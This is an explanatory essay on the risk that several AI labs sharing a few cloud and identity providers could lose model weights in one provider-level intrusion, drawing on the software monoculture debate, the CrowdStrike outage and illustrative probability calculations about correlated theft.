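# The security risk of AI labs sharing a few cloud and identity providers

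## How AI labs rent computers, storage and sign-in services

Several frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, train and run those models on computers owned by a few large cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Some labs also rely on these companies to check who may sign in. Whether one break-in at a shared provider could expose several labs' models depends largely on who runs each part of a rented system and what that party can access.

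### Model weights and their copies

A trained AI model is stored mostly as a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. The weights are the product of everything the lab spent on computing, data and research. In a report on how to protect them, the American research organisation RAND (2024) put the weights of frontier models in the terabytes (thousands of gigabytes) and expected them to grow. A rival who wanted to reproduce the weights honestly would need a comparable computing budget, the data and the training methods, none of which a thief needs to copy them. RAND names only two further requirements for the thief, which are enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure that engineers chose before training began. Running a model costs very little compared with training it. The architecture is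 hard to keep secret because many employees need to know it and one of them could memorise it. A thief might even infer it from the weights.

When a model's weights are stolen, the lab also loses control over how the model is used. Many safeguards are built into the weights, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, so anyone who has the weights could remove the safeguards and pass on an unrestricted version. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that the weights can also reveal part of how the lab made them.

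Nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights as of December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). RAND had earlier counted one case, arguably two, in which a leading model of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. The two findings are consistent if a leak does not count as a theft. The lack of publicly confirmed thefts is fairly weak evidence of safety, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public.

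Know-how spreads through conversations, documents and memories, but a lab can keep weights on a small number of guarded servers, which RAND treats as a precondition for many other protections. Commercial use makes this harder. RAND considers five settings in which a lab must protect weights: training, research on finished models, internal use by staff, public access over the internet, and installation at another organisation. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of AI chips, contrasts training with serving, or running the finished model to answer users' requests. Training tends to run on uniform, purpose-built clusters under tight control. Serving spreads over rented chips, shared data centres and many regions, and the same weights stay in use across millions of requests. Each serving site needs a copy of the weights, so a lab may have to keep copies in many places, including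 on machines it doesn't own.

### Who runs each layer

Each customer of a cloud company gets a separate space, called a tenant, on equipment and software that many customers share. The provider and the customer divide the security work. Under the *Shared Responsibility Model* of Amazon Web Services (AWS), AWS secures everything from the physical building up to the software that divides machines among customers, and the customer secures what it installs on top. RAND notes that organisations gain various protections simply by using modern cloud platforms, and that at the lowest level of security they do better with existing products than with home-made ones.

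The provider alone controls the building and the hardware. Its technicians can touch the disks, but stealing one would gain a thief very little. Microsoft encrypts the data on its disks and doesn't give technicians the keys, and AWS requires staff to destroy or wipe every storage device before it leaves a data centre.

A program called a hypervisor splits a physical server into virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. The provider runs the hypervisor, and the customer runs the operating system and programs inside its own virtual machine. The hypervisor matters a great deal for the security of model weights, because they normally sit in memory in readable form while the model is answering requests. Amazon says that under its current design, Nitro, no person or system can log in to the underlying server or read the memory of a customer's machine. It says that even its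 most privileged employees must do maintenance through a limited set of logged commands, none of which gives access to customer data. AWSInsider (2024) reported that Amazon applied the same claim to machines with graphics processors and AI chips, and named model weights among the things an operator should be unable to reach.

Unlike Amazon, which claims that the technical means of access do not exist, Microsoft says it can give its support staff access to customer data under strict rules. By default, they have no such access, and the company has no accounts of its own on customers' virtual machines. An engineer who needs access for a support case applies for temporary permission, limited to the task. Customers who switch on a feature called Customer Lockbox can approve or reject requests to see their data, and a request lapses after four days without an answer. Microsoft lists exceptions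 for emergencies (including the investigation of a security incident), accidental exposure during troubleshooting, and legal demands from outside. Both companies are describing how their own systems should work when employees use the approved tools. An intruder who found a flaw in the hypervisor, or in the system that grants permissions, would not be bound by these restrictions.

Between runs, labs keep model weights in a storage service. The provider operates the hardware, operating system and storage software, while the customer decides who may read which data and chooses among encryption options. AWS says its staff have no technical means of reaching customer data in some products, and gives its virtual machines and key service as examples. It does not name S3, its main storage service. For S3, Amazon relies on encryption with keys that it says it cannot use without the customer's direct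 authorisation. But a storage service has to return usable data to anyone it accepts as authorised, so the provider's software commonly handles the content in readable form even where no employee does.

A key management service guards the keys that encrypt a customer's data. By default, Microsoft creates and stores these keys. Customers can control their own keys instead, but the keys remain in a Microsoft service, Azure Key Vault, where employees cannot directly reach them. Microsoft encrypts the data with one key and encrypts that key with a second, which nobody can export from the vault. At Amazon, a service must present cryptographic proof of a customer's authorisation before acting on that customer's data in another service, and by design no master key can bypass this requirement. With these arrangements, someone who copies encrypted files from a disk cannot read them, but there is much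 less protection against someone the system treats as an authorised reader, because it will decrypt the files on request.

Customers use the control plane, the provider's own management systems, to create and configure what they rent. Microsoft's *Azure control plane and data plane* explains that in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, a customer creates a storage account through the control plane, then reads and writes files through a separate route, the data plane. A single service, Azure Resource Manager, handles every control plane request. Microsoft runs it, and the customer's administrators send it instructions. The right to manage an account does not usually include the right to read its data. However, an administrator whose role includes permission to list the account's access keys can use them to open the data. Microsoft recommends that customers disable this older method of access.

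An identity provider is a service that checks who a person or program is and issues proof that other systems accept. Microsoft runs one called Entra ID and holds the secret that lets other systems trust its proof. Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* lists accounts and identities as the customer's responsibility for every type of cloud service. That is true of deciding who gets an account and keeping its password safe, but not of running the identity service or holding its secret.

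The lab's own software is the top layer. OpenAI has published an outline of its security design, and its job adverts describe work on this layer. In the undated advert *Software Engineer, Identity Infrastructure Engineering*, the company wants tools that protect model weights across the clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which other labs also use. A second advert, *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform*, sets the goal of replacing "broad standing privilege" with narrow, time-limited access for staff, programs and AI agents. This is an aim, and it suggests that some broad standing access remained when OpenAI wrote the advert. Such a system can sharply reduce the number of employees who can access the weights, but it protects less against problems in the layers underneath because it runs on them.

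### One request from sign-in to file

Suppose that a researcher at a lab which rents from Azure wants to open a storage account that holds weights. The researcher first signs in to Entra ID. At this point the lab is trusting its own administrators, who created the account; the researcher's computer; and Microsoft's check that the person signing in is the right one. (Often a program makes the request instead, and Azure can give the program an identity of its own.)

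Entra ID then issues a token, a short-lived digital pass that records the holder's identity and tenant, the issuer, the service it is for and when it expires. By default Microsoft sets the lifetime at random between 60 and 90 minutes, though some settings make it longer. Entra ID signs each token so that people can't write their own. Microsoft keeps secret the private key that creates the signatures and publishes a matching public key, which anybody can use to verify a signature but not to create one. It changes the keys periodically. Microsoft also publishes a list of public keys that works across tenants, so a single key can verify tokens from many customers. The tenant number inside each token identifies the customer.

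The researcher's software now sends the token to the storage service with the request. A service that receives a token should verify the signature, confirm the issuer and check that the token was meant for it. Microsoft publishes these rules for services that customers build and excludes its own products, so the storage service may check tokens somewhat differently, but it trusts the issuer in the same way.

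The storage service checks for both a valid token and a role that lets the researcher read the data. The lab's administrators assign these roles, and they can limit a role to one container of files or extend it to every storage account in a group of subscriptions. Microsoft advises using the narrowest scope that meets the need. If the role allows access, the key management service unlocks the encryption and the file opens.

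The storage service checks only the token and the role, and nobody confirms with the lab that the request is real. Of the parties the lab trusts in this process, only the researcher and the administrators work for the lab. Microsoft runs the identity provider, the storage service, the key management service, the control plane that records the roles, and the hypervisor, and it employs the building's staff. A second lab on Azure would have different administrators but would also depend on Microsoft for the rest.

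### Outages, tenant breaches and provider-level intrusions

News reports and company statements often use "incident" for three different kinds of event. One is an outage, in which a service stops working. Many customers may lose access at once, but an outage doesn't give anyone new access or move the model weights. A lab may even still be able to reach its files. When Azure's control plane is down, customers can't use it to create or reconfigure machines, but they can still read and write stored data because those requests don't go through the control plane. Outages help show how many customers depend on one component, but they are poor evidence about theft.

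A tenant breach is a break-in to one customer's space, typically through that customer's own accounts, staff or settings. The provider's systems may work as designed but accept a genuine sign-in token from the wrong person. The harm can be serious, but it is limited to that customer. A break-in at OpenAI in early 2023 affected only that lab, though it may not have involved a rented system. According to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*, the intruder entered an online forum where employees discussed the company's technology, and is not believed to have obtained training data, algorithms or customer data. OpenAI told its staff and board that April but did not tell the public.

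A provider-level intrusion is a break-in to the provider's own systems, including the hypervisor, key management, control plane and identity provider that serve all its customers. It is the only one of these events that can expose many customers' secrets at once, and whether it does depends on which system the intruder reaches. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems among the breaches at leading AI companies. An intruder who can read a provider's internal email would still need a further step to open a customer's storage account. An intruder with a signing key would have a much shorter route. RAND's list of 38 ways to attack model weights includes access to secret material that undermines a security protocol, and a signing key fits that description.

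## The software monoculture argument from 2003 to the CrowdStrike outage

The fear that one break-in could expose many customers is a new form of an old worry in computer security. In the early 2000s, people worried about millions of separate computers running copies of the same program, and they mostly feared disruption. Researchers borrowed the word "monoculture" from farming to describe wide reliance on one product, which lets one flaw affect many users together. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) is the best-known statement of the argument, and much of the later debate about shared suppliers repeats its points or those of its critics.

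### The case against Windows

Dan Geer was chief technology officer of the security consultancy @stake, and his six co-authors were also security specialists. They wrote about Microsoft and cited an estimate that Windows had more than 97% of its market.

The 2003 argument against software monoculture starts from the observation that an attack over a network exploits a flaw already present in the software. Copies of a program have the same flaws, so an attack that works on one computer will probably work on others running the same program.

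Geer and colleagues then distinguished two ways an attack could threaten a whole society. It could hit something unique and indispensable, such as air traffic control, or it could spread from one ordinary computer to the next. They worried less about unique targets, since a country can assign its best people to protect them. A worm, a program that copies itself across a network, turns each computer it infects into a new attacker, and two worms called Nimda and Slammer had recently spread this way through Windows machines. Spare computers don't protect against a worm the way a backup generator protects against a breakdown. Two generators rarely break down on the same day, but a worm that can infect one Windows server can also infect its identical backup. Geer and colleagues concluded that the only protection against such a cascade was to run more than one kind of system.

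*CyberInsecurity* also argued that Windows had far more flaws than its competitors. It combined a rule of thumb that a program's complexity grows with the square of its length with estimates that Microsoft's operating systems were four to six times as long as rival ones. From this it proposed assuming that Windows had roughly 15 to 35 times as many flaws. This is the weakest step in the report, because it includes no count of actual flaws and the result depends on flaws rising in exact proportion to complexity. The evidence about patching is better. Microsoft had issued 39 mandatory patches by mid-September 2003, about one every six days, and few users could keep up. A patch for the flaw that Slammer exploited had been available for six months before the worm spread.

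Geer and colleagues argued that lock-in kept customers on Windows. Microsoft had tied its applications closely to Windows through undocumented connections that it could change at will, so rivals could not build replacements for individual parts. Anyone who needed to exchange Office files with other people needed Office, and therefore Windows. Geer and colleagues thought lock-in made the security problem worse as well as permanent, because the tight connections added complexity.

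The points about shared flaws and cascades would hold for any dominant product. In an interview quoted in InternetNews' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*, Geer said it "would be just as bad" if everybody ran Linux, a free alternative to Windows. The blog Freedom to Tinker (2004) distinguished two reasons why common products suffer more infections. Attackers prefer them because there are more victims, and a worm that tries computers at random succeeds more often when most of them run the program it can infect. Only the second reason depends on infection spreading from machine to machine, so attackers' preference for large targets applies just as well to a cloud company.

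Geer and colleagues wanted governments to act. Their most concrete proposal was that no operating system should make up more than 50% of the computers in a critical industry or in government. They rejected the idea of splitting Microsoft into an operating system company and an applications company, which they thought would produce two monopolies. They preferred to make Microsoft offer Office on other systems, or publish enough about its protocols for others to write alternatives, and they suggested that users harmed by security flaws should be able to sue. The report closes with three demands on Microsoft:

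- publish the specifications of the interfaces to the main parts of Windows and Office;
- help other companies to develop alternative components that customers could plug in;
- work with industry groups on the specifications of future interfaces.

The 50% limit looks too generous given simulations that Geer later cited. In them, Sean Gorman of George Mason University found that the danger rose sharply once a single platform ran on about 43% of a network's computers.

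The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members included some of Microsoft's biggest rivals, published the report on Wednesday 24 September 2003. The next day @stake, which had Microsoft as a client, announced that Geer no longer worked there. The company's stated reasons, quoted by E-Commerce Times, were that it had not sanctioned his participation or the report's release, and that the report's "values and opinions" were "not in line with @stake's views". Both @stake and Microsoft denied that Microsoft was involved, according to HeraldNet's *Critic of Microsoft software loses his job* (2003). Geer was not convinced, though he accepted that nobody would ever be able to establish whether it was. Fisher (2003) reported in *Security Expert Geer Sounds Off on Dismissal* that the company dated his departure to the Tuesday, but that he had spoken to reporters as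 an @stake employee on the Wednesday. In a Computerworld story excerpted on the mailing list Full Disclosure, @stake's director of research did not dispute the basic premise about diversity but found the report one-sided. An unnamed official at the company told the same reporter that the issue was "respect for clients".

### A calculation about one weak machine

In December 2005, Geer tried to quantify the risk to a single organisation. His article, *Monoculture on the Back of the Envelope*, appeared in *;login:*, the magazine of the computing association USENIX.

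Suppose an organisation has *y* computers, each with the same small chance *x* of catching an infection from outside over some period. Each computer has a 1 − *x* chance of escaping, so the chance that they all escape is (1 − *x*)^*y*, and the chance that at least one catches the infection is 1 − (1 − *x*)^*y*. Geer set this last expression equal to one half and solved for *x*, which gives *x* = 1 − 0.5^(1/*y*). For 5,000 computers, *x* is about 0.00014, or 1 in 7,200. For 100,000, it is about 1 in 144,000.

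He then applied the result to browsing. If there are 25 million websites and each of an organisation's 5,000 employees visits one at random, about 3,400 infected sites are enough to make an infection at the organisation more likely than not.

The arithmetic is correct, but it shows less about monoculture than the title suggests, because the formula doesn't measure how similar the computers are. Similarity enters through a separate assumption, which is itself in dispute, that an infection spreads to everything inside the organisation once it gets in. The formula also treats each computer's chance of infection as independent, which is doubtful if they all run the same software.

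Geer also estimated in the article that attackers had some control over perhaps 15% of the world's desktop computers. He assumed 30,000 new infections a day, each lasting 100 days before repair, and 200 million PCs. Those figures give 3 million infected machines, or 1.5%, so he seems to have misplaced a decimal point.

### What the critics got right

Most companies kept standardising on Windows, mainly to save money. In *Monopoly Considered Harmful* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), Dave Aucsmith of Microsoft replied to Geer that an airline standardises its fleet to save on purchase, operation and maintenance, rather than buying as many types of aircraft as possible in case a design defect grounds one of them. Continental Airlines, whose operations Slammer had disrupted, considered diversifying its computer systems but found that it would need specialist staff for each one, its head of information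 security told eWeek in *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

Geer never disputed the cost of diversity. In a public debate with Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief security strategist, he told the audience "if you think security is expensive, try insecurity" (Geer, 2004, *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security?*). The slogan doesn't settle how much diversity is worth buying. He was more careful in ACM Queue's *The Evolution of Security*, where he granted that an organisation might be able to manage all its machines if they are alike, but wrote that no single infection can get them all if they differ.

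Security skill is also scarce, and Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report, came to think that it had played this down. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010) wrote that one operating system locked down by experts is far more secure than two set up by less expert staff. This is a strong point in favour of large cloud companies, which can afford the experts.

Michael Gartenberg, an analyst at Jupiter Research, argued in a research note quoted by InternetNews that any popular system will attract attackers. Of 29 recent advisories from a leading US centre for reporting security flaws, 16 involved Linux or other open-source products, so a company that switched from Windows would get a different set of flaws, and one that mixed systems would have to deal with both. The count also casts doubt on the claim that Windows had 15 to 35 times as many flaws, although advisories are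 only a rough guide to flaws. Geer conceded most of this in his remark about an all-Linux world. He wanted an attack to find fewer victims, which doesn't require any of the alternatives to be safer than Windows.

Another objection was that no monoculture existed. The security specialist Marcus Ranum pointed out that Windows computers differ in their settings, patches, firewalls and antivirus software. Geer replied that "monoculture" refers to shared vulnerabilities, which machines can have without being identical. The Storm worm's limited spread partly supported Ranum's objection. Schneier noted that the worm infected between 1 and 10 million of the more than a billion computers it could have infected, partly because of such local differences.

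*Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture* (Fisher, 2004) reports Charney's counterargument that Slammer had infected a tiny fraction of 1% of the machines on the internet and still slowed the network measurably. If so few machines can do that much harm, he said, the world would need millions of operating systems, and having two would make little difference.

For stolen secrets, the most important objection to software diversity is that a mixed network has more weak points. Schneier argued that a network is roughly as secure as its least secure component, so adding a different system gives an attacker another way in. A workshop reached a similar view in October 2007 for the US Air Force, which planned to put nearly the same software on all its desktop computers and wanted to know whether this was wise. In Fred Schneider's report on the workshop, *Homogeneous Enclave Software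 Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (2008), he and Ken Birman, both Cornell computer scientists, explained that machines inside a protected group usually trust one another. An attacker can break into the easiest machine and use that trust to reach the rest, and a varied group gives the attacker more kinds of machine to choose from.

Geer's argument and this objection are about different harms. A second system helps prevent everything from stopping at once, because half the machines keep working. But if both systems hold the same secret, a thief needs to break into only one of them. After the CrowdStrike outage, Geer (2024) drew a related distinction in *It Is Time to Act*, writing that redundant components make a random fault less likely to bring down a whole system but make a deliberate one more likely to do so. A lab that keeps copies of its weights in many places is therefore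 better protected against random faults but somewhat more exposed to deliberate ones.

### Diversity inside one product

Customers may not have to choose between one supplier and several. Geer said that Stephanie Forrest, a computer scientist at the University of New Mexico, probably deserved credit for the word monoculture, and she proposed making copies of the same program differ from one another. In *Building Diverse Computer Systems*, Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997) accepted that uniform software is cheaper, easier to debug and simpler to maintain, but they thought computers were more alike than they needed to be. A program has to behave the same everywhere, but the exact position of its data in memory usually doesn't matter to the user.

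In a buffer overflow, a common kind of attack, a program accepts more input than it has room for, and the excess overwrites neighbouring memory that controls what the program does next. The attacker has to know how far that memory is from where the input is stored. Forrest and colleagues modified a compiler, the tool that turns a programmer's text into a runnable program, so that it added a random amount of empty space to certain parts of memory. A known attack on a Linux printing program then failed. The added space made a negligible difference to the speed of two other programs they tested. The result covers only one attack, and the paper described a weakness that the method left open.

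Microsoft adopted a related idea. In 2006 it announced that Windows Vista would place important areas of memory at random positions, and Geer told eWeek that he felt "total vindication". The feature gave Microsoft some of the benefit of diversity without requiring customers to buy or learn a second system.

Birman and Schneider divided attacks into those that exploit bad settings, errors in the software, or misplaced trust between machines. A monoculture helps prevent bad settings, because experts can work out one configuration and apply it everywhere. It also makes software errors more dangerous, though randomisation counters some of that danger. The workshop therefore recommended that the Air Force go ahead with its uniform desktops and move quickly to Vista. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) later defended this combination as sensible.

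Randomisation stops an attack only with some probability, and when it does, the program usually crashes. That may be little comfort to a military commander who needs the system to keep running, but an owner of secrets would normally prefer a crash to a theft. Birman and Schneider had no ready defence against misplaced trust. Randomisation does little about it, because an intruder who holds a genuine key doesn't need to know where anything sits in memory.

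### The outage of 19 July 2024

Twenty-one years after the report, a mistake by the security company CrowdStrike stopped millions of Windows computers within hours. Its Falcon product includes a sensor, a program that runs on each customer's computer and watches for signs of attack. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike regularly sends the sensors new detection rules so that they can recognise new methods of attack without a new version of the program.

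CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the outage to a type of rule, introduced in February 2024, that required 21 inputs when the code supplying them provided only 20. Tests did not reveal the mismatch because the test rules accepted any value for the 21st input, as did the first rules that CrowdStrike sent to customers. On 19 July the company released a rule that required a specific value for that input. A checking program had approved the rule on the assumption that all 21 inputs would be supplied. CrowdStrike's sensor software on customers' computers tried to read the missing input from beyond the end of the list, which crashed Windows.

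CrowdStrike did not release the rule in stages. *The CrowdStrike Outage and Market-Driven Brittleness* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2024) argued that sending the change to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone would have avoided a major failure, but that companies have little commercial reason to be slow and careful. CrowdStrike has since added staged releases and now lets customers choose when and where to install new rules.

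Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the outage affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers. The harm was much wider than that share suggests because many CrowdStrike customers run critical services. Airlines cancelled nearly 7,000 flights, and some hospitals and emergency telephone lines lost their systems. Charney had made the same observation about Slammer twenty years earlier, but used it to argue against diversification. A limit on the market share of operating systems would not have flagged a product that ran on under 1% of Windows machines.

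*CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024), by the insurance company Parametrix, is the source of the usual cost estimate, $5.4 billion in direct losses for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. About a quarter of these companies were disrupted, including every airline among them. The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* gives Parametrix's breakdown by sector: $1.94 billion in healthcare, $1.15 billion in finance and $0.86 billion in air travel. These modelled estimates exclude smaller companies, foreign companies and knock-on effects, so the total was probably higher. Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of the losses, or $0.54 billion to $1.08 billion. The risk-modelling firm CyberCube put insured losses across the market at between $400 million and $1.5 billion, according to CIO Dive.

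The outage is good evidence for the basic claim from 2003 that copies of a program fail together. Diversity also helped, as Geer and colleagues had predicted. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* explained that Linux and Mac computers did not use the faulty file and kept running. Parametrix found that software companies, which mostly run Linux on their cloud machines, were among the least affected.

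However, the fault reached each computer directly from a supplier that the customers trusted, rather than spreading from one computer to another. It arrived through a channel they had installed for security. Ranum's local differences presumably helped little, since a firewall that lets a security product receive its updates will also let in a bad one. Gartenberg had advised companies to install patches promptly and not to bother with diversity. Prompt updates are still the right policy against worms, but in this case the machines that received the new rules crashed.

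The outage involved no intruder and no theft. CrowdStrike wrote that the error made the sensor read from the wrong place in memory and did not allow anyone to write there at will. Like other outages, this one is poor evidence about theft, but it shows how much power one supplier had over millions of machines that belonged to other people. Someone who took over CrowdStrike's update channel could presumably have used it to do something less noticeable than crash those machines.

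People also drew opposite lessons about concentration. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argued that with more vendors the same breaches and glitches could become more frequent. That may well be true, and it is compatible with Geer's view, because he worried about failures that happen everywhere at once. Such a failure can affect people very differently from many small ones, even if the average damage is the same.

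### From copied programs to running services

Just Security, an online law and policy journal, used the outage to draw attention to the cloud, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google control about two-thirds of the world market. Each Windows or Falcon customer runs its own copy of the software, while all the customers of a cloud or identity service send requests to a system that the provider runs.

A flaw in a central service is much easier to repair, because the provider can correct it once and protect every customer, including those who never heard that there was a problem. Patching separate machines takes longer. In 2004, Geer cited a finding by the security firm Qualys that patching follows a half-life: in each successive period, half of the remaining vulnerable machines get the patch, so the job is never finished. The repair of the CrowdStrike machines was also slow. TechRadar's *Microsoft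 believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* reported that staff had to apply the fix to each computer by hand unless they could automate it. It took until 29 July for about 99% of the sensors to come back online. A central service also resembles the unique targets that Geer and colleagues thought a society could defend by concentrating skilled people and money around them.

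The same arrangement helps an intruder. A worm has to get past each organisation's defences separately, and its spread gives people some warning. An intruder inside a shared service may not need to spread, because customers' systems already accept what the service sends them. Differences between customers' networks, which limited the Storm worm, then offer much less protection.

A theft is also harder to notice than a crash, and harder to undo. Geer wrote in 2024 that the highest goal of security engineering is "no silent failure", since nobody can respond to a failure they don't know about. The CrowdStrike failure was obvious as soon as the screens went blue, but an intruder who copies files may leave everything working normally. A later repair protects customers only against further theft. Nearly all of the crashed computers were working again ten days later, whereas a lab cannot regain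 control of weights that someone has copied.

The number of customers an intruder can reach depends on which part of the service they share. Birman and Schneider warned in 2008 that an attacker who compromised a hypervisor would gain control of every server running on it. But a cloud company runs a separate copy of the hypervisor on each physical machine. This is still close to the old monoculture, because the copies share a flaw that the attacker has to exploit on one machine after another. An intruder who wants to reach many tenants through a signing key their systems all accept has to steal it only once.

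## How sharing a provider changes the odds of theft

One intrusion at a shared provider can expose several labs, but sharing also leaves thieves with fewer providers worth breaking into. A small calculation shows how these effects balance. Its probabilities are made up for illustration and are not estimates of the real risk.

### Three labs and three providers

Suppose there are three labs and three equally secure cloud providers. Each provider has a 1% chance per year of an intrusion that exposes all the weights it holds, and an intrusion at one provider does not make intrusions at the others more likely. For simplicity, suppose that an intruder who can reach a lab's weights always copies them.

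If each lab rents from a different provider, each has a 99% chance of keeping its weights safe for the year. The chance that all three do is 0.99³, or 97.03%, which leaves a 2.97% chance that at least one lab loses its weights. (Geer used the same formula in 2005 for infections inside one organisation.) All three labs lose their weights only if all three providers suffer an intrusion in the same year, a chance of 0.01³, or one in a million.

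If all three labs rent from one provider, there is a 1% chance that thieves steal from all of them, and otherwise they steal from none. Some labs keep copies with several providers. If every lab keeps a copy with every provider, an intrusion at any provider exposes all three labs, so the chance of theft from all of them rises to 2.97%.

| Arrangement | At least one lab loses its weights | All three labs lose their weights | Average number of labs losing weights per year |
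|---|---|---|---|
| A different provider for each lab | 2.97% | 0.0001% | 0.03 |
| One provider for all labs | 1% | 1% | 0.03 |
| Every lab on every provider | 2.97% | 2.97% | 0.089 |

Moving three labs from separate providers to a single shared one leaves the average number of labs that suffer a theft each year unchanged. It cuts the chance of any theft to about a third of what it was, but makes the loss of all three labs' weights 10,000 times as likely. Each lab's own risk is 1% a year in both cases, so a lab that considers only that risk has no reason to avoid the provider its rivals use. Somebody who has to worry about all three labs, such as a government or an insurer, has a reason to prefer separate providers.

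### What insurers learned about correlated losses

An insurer can cover many customers cheaply only if they don't all claim in the same year. *Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance* (Bohme and Kataria, 2006) separates correlation inside a firm, where one event damages many of its systems, from correlation across firms, where one event damages many policyholders. A dishonest employee, for example, can do great damage inside one firm but seldom affects others. Correlation inside a firm influences whether the firm wants insurance, and correlation across firms influences what the insurer charges. *On the Limits of Cyber-Insurance* (2006), by the same two researchers, describes high correlation as a unique aspect of cyber risk.

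Evidence for this correlation was mostly anecdotal until Bohme and Kataria estimated it from the records of decoy computers that log attacks over a network. They described their results as rough. Decoys are better at catching automated attacks than a patient attempt to steal one company's secrets, so the estimates are of little use for judging the risk of weight theft. The distinction between the two kinds of correlation is more useful here than these figures.

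An insurer of the three imaginary labs would expect to pay the same amount on average whether or not they shared a provider. But to cover all but the worst year in a thousand, it would need more money in reserve if they did. With separate providers, it would need enough for only one claim, because the chance that two or more labs claim in the same year is about 0.03%. With a shared provider, it would need enough for three. Böhme, Laube and Riek (2019) explain in *A Fundamental Approach to Cyber Risk Analysis* that vulnerabilities common to many firms make very large total losses more likely, and they name dependence on one cloud provider as a possible single point of failure. They also say that in the early 2000s, fear of a "cyber hurricane" led reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, to stop covering cyber risk.

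Böhme and colleagues also analyzed a game between two connected firms, in which a breach at one can spread to the other. Each firm chooses between low and high spending on security. Both would be better off if both spent more, but each does better by spending less, whatever the other does. Labs on a shared provider face a similar problem if they have to press or pay the provider for stronger security. The lab that does so spends the money or effort, and its rivals get much of the benefit.

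### Why "one in a million" is too low

The one-in-a-million figure for separate providers depends heavily on the assumption that intrusions are independent. Böhme and colleagues warn that modeling threats as random works better for opportunistic attackers than for those who pick a victim and adapt their methods. For the second group, they recommend worst-case analysis and game theory. Anyone trying to steal frontier weights probably belongs to that group and may well want weights from more than one lab.

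Suppose that in one year out of ten a capable state attacks all three providers, with a 10% chance of success at each, and that nobody tries in the other years. Each provider's average risk is still 1% a year. But the chance that all three are breached in the same year is now 0.1 × 0.1³, or 0.01%, which is a hundred times the earlier figure.

The providers may also have more in common than their customers realise. *Heading Off Correlated Failures through Independence-as-a-Service* (2014) proposed a system for finding hidden dependencies between seemingly independent cloud services, because such dependencies can defeat the purpose of a backup. The paper was about reliability, but an intruder could also exploit a shared component. Even a 0.1% yearly chance of an intrusion through something all three providers use would account for nearly all the risk of losing every lab's weights. Separate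 providers would still make that loss less likely than a shared one would, but by a factor of about ten rather than 10,000.

### A second copy helps against outages and hurts against theft

The usual reason to add a second provider is to keep a service running when the first one fails. Suppose each provider also has a 1% yearly chance of a serious outage, independent of the others, and that either can carry the lab's whole load. A lab with one provider then has a 1% chance of going offline each year. A lab with two goes offline only if both fail at the same time, and the chance that both fail even in the same year is 0.01%. But adding the second provider nearly doubles the chance that the lab's weights are stolen, from 1% to 1.99%, because a thief needs only one copy.

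Reiter and Birman pointed out in *How to Securely Replicate* (1994) that running a service on many servers can create security risks, since many servers are harder to protect than one. They designed a service that still gives correct answers when an intruder controls some of its servers. They split the secret key that signs the answers among the servers, so that several must cooperate to produce a signature and an intruder with too few shares cannot forge one. The design does not protect secret data that each server holds in full.

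Splitting the secret itself does reduce the risk of theft. If a key exists only as three shares, one with each provider, and any two are enough to use it, a thief has to break into two providers. With the probabilities above, the chance of that in a given year is about 0.03%, and the owner can still use the key if one provider goes down. This works well for a small secret that a system needs only briefly, but it is much harder with model weights, because every site that serves the model needs them in usable form.

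In his 2005 article, Geer described two possible responses to monoculture. An organisation could embrace it, because identical machines allow consistent management of risk, or avoid it "in the name of survivability". A lab trying to protect its weights can add variety without adding a copy by moving them all to a provider that its rivals do not use. If it instead spreads copies over three providers, and other labs do the same, they all become vulnerable to the same intrusions. In the illustration, spreading copies this way does at least as badly as either of the other arrangements on every measure of theft.

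### What the labs' own defences change

The calculation so far applies to an intruder who gets everything once inside a provider. In practice a lab may hold some of its own keys, limit what each role can access or notice unusual downloads. Let *p* be the yearly chance of an intrusion at the provider and *r* the chance that the intrusion reaches a particular lab's weights. If the intruder's success at each lab is independent of its success at the others, all three labs on a shared provider lose their weights with probability *p* × *r*³. With *p* at 1% and *r* at 0.5, that is 0.125%, an eighth of the earlier 1%. The chance that at least one lab loses its weights falls much less, from 1% to 0.875%.

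The same defences would also help labs on separate providers. Each lab would have a 0.5% chance of losing its weights, and the chance of all three losing theirs would be 0.005³, or about one in eight million. Sharing a provider still makes that total loss 10,000 times as likely, because *r*³ appears in both results and cancels out.

The assumption that *r* is independent across labs is also doubtful. Customers of one cloud company tend to follow the same guidance and use the same key service, identity provider and default settings, so a method that gets an intruder past one lab's protections is likely to work on the next. If the protections always hold or fail together, the chance of losing all three labs' weights is *p* × *r*, or 0.5%, four times the figure for independent protections.

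Engineers who build safety systems for aircraft and nuclear reactors sometimes have separate teams write different versions of the same program, hoping that the versions will not fail at the same time. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, reviewed the results and found that the assumption of independent failures had proved "not to be tenable". Using several versions increases reliability somewhat, but researchers disagreed about how much, and the dependence between failures is hard to measure. If programs written by separate teams cannot be assumed to fail independently, labs that build on the same provider's tools have little reason to expect that their defences will.

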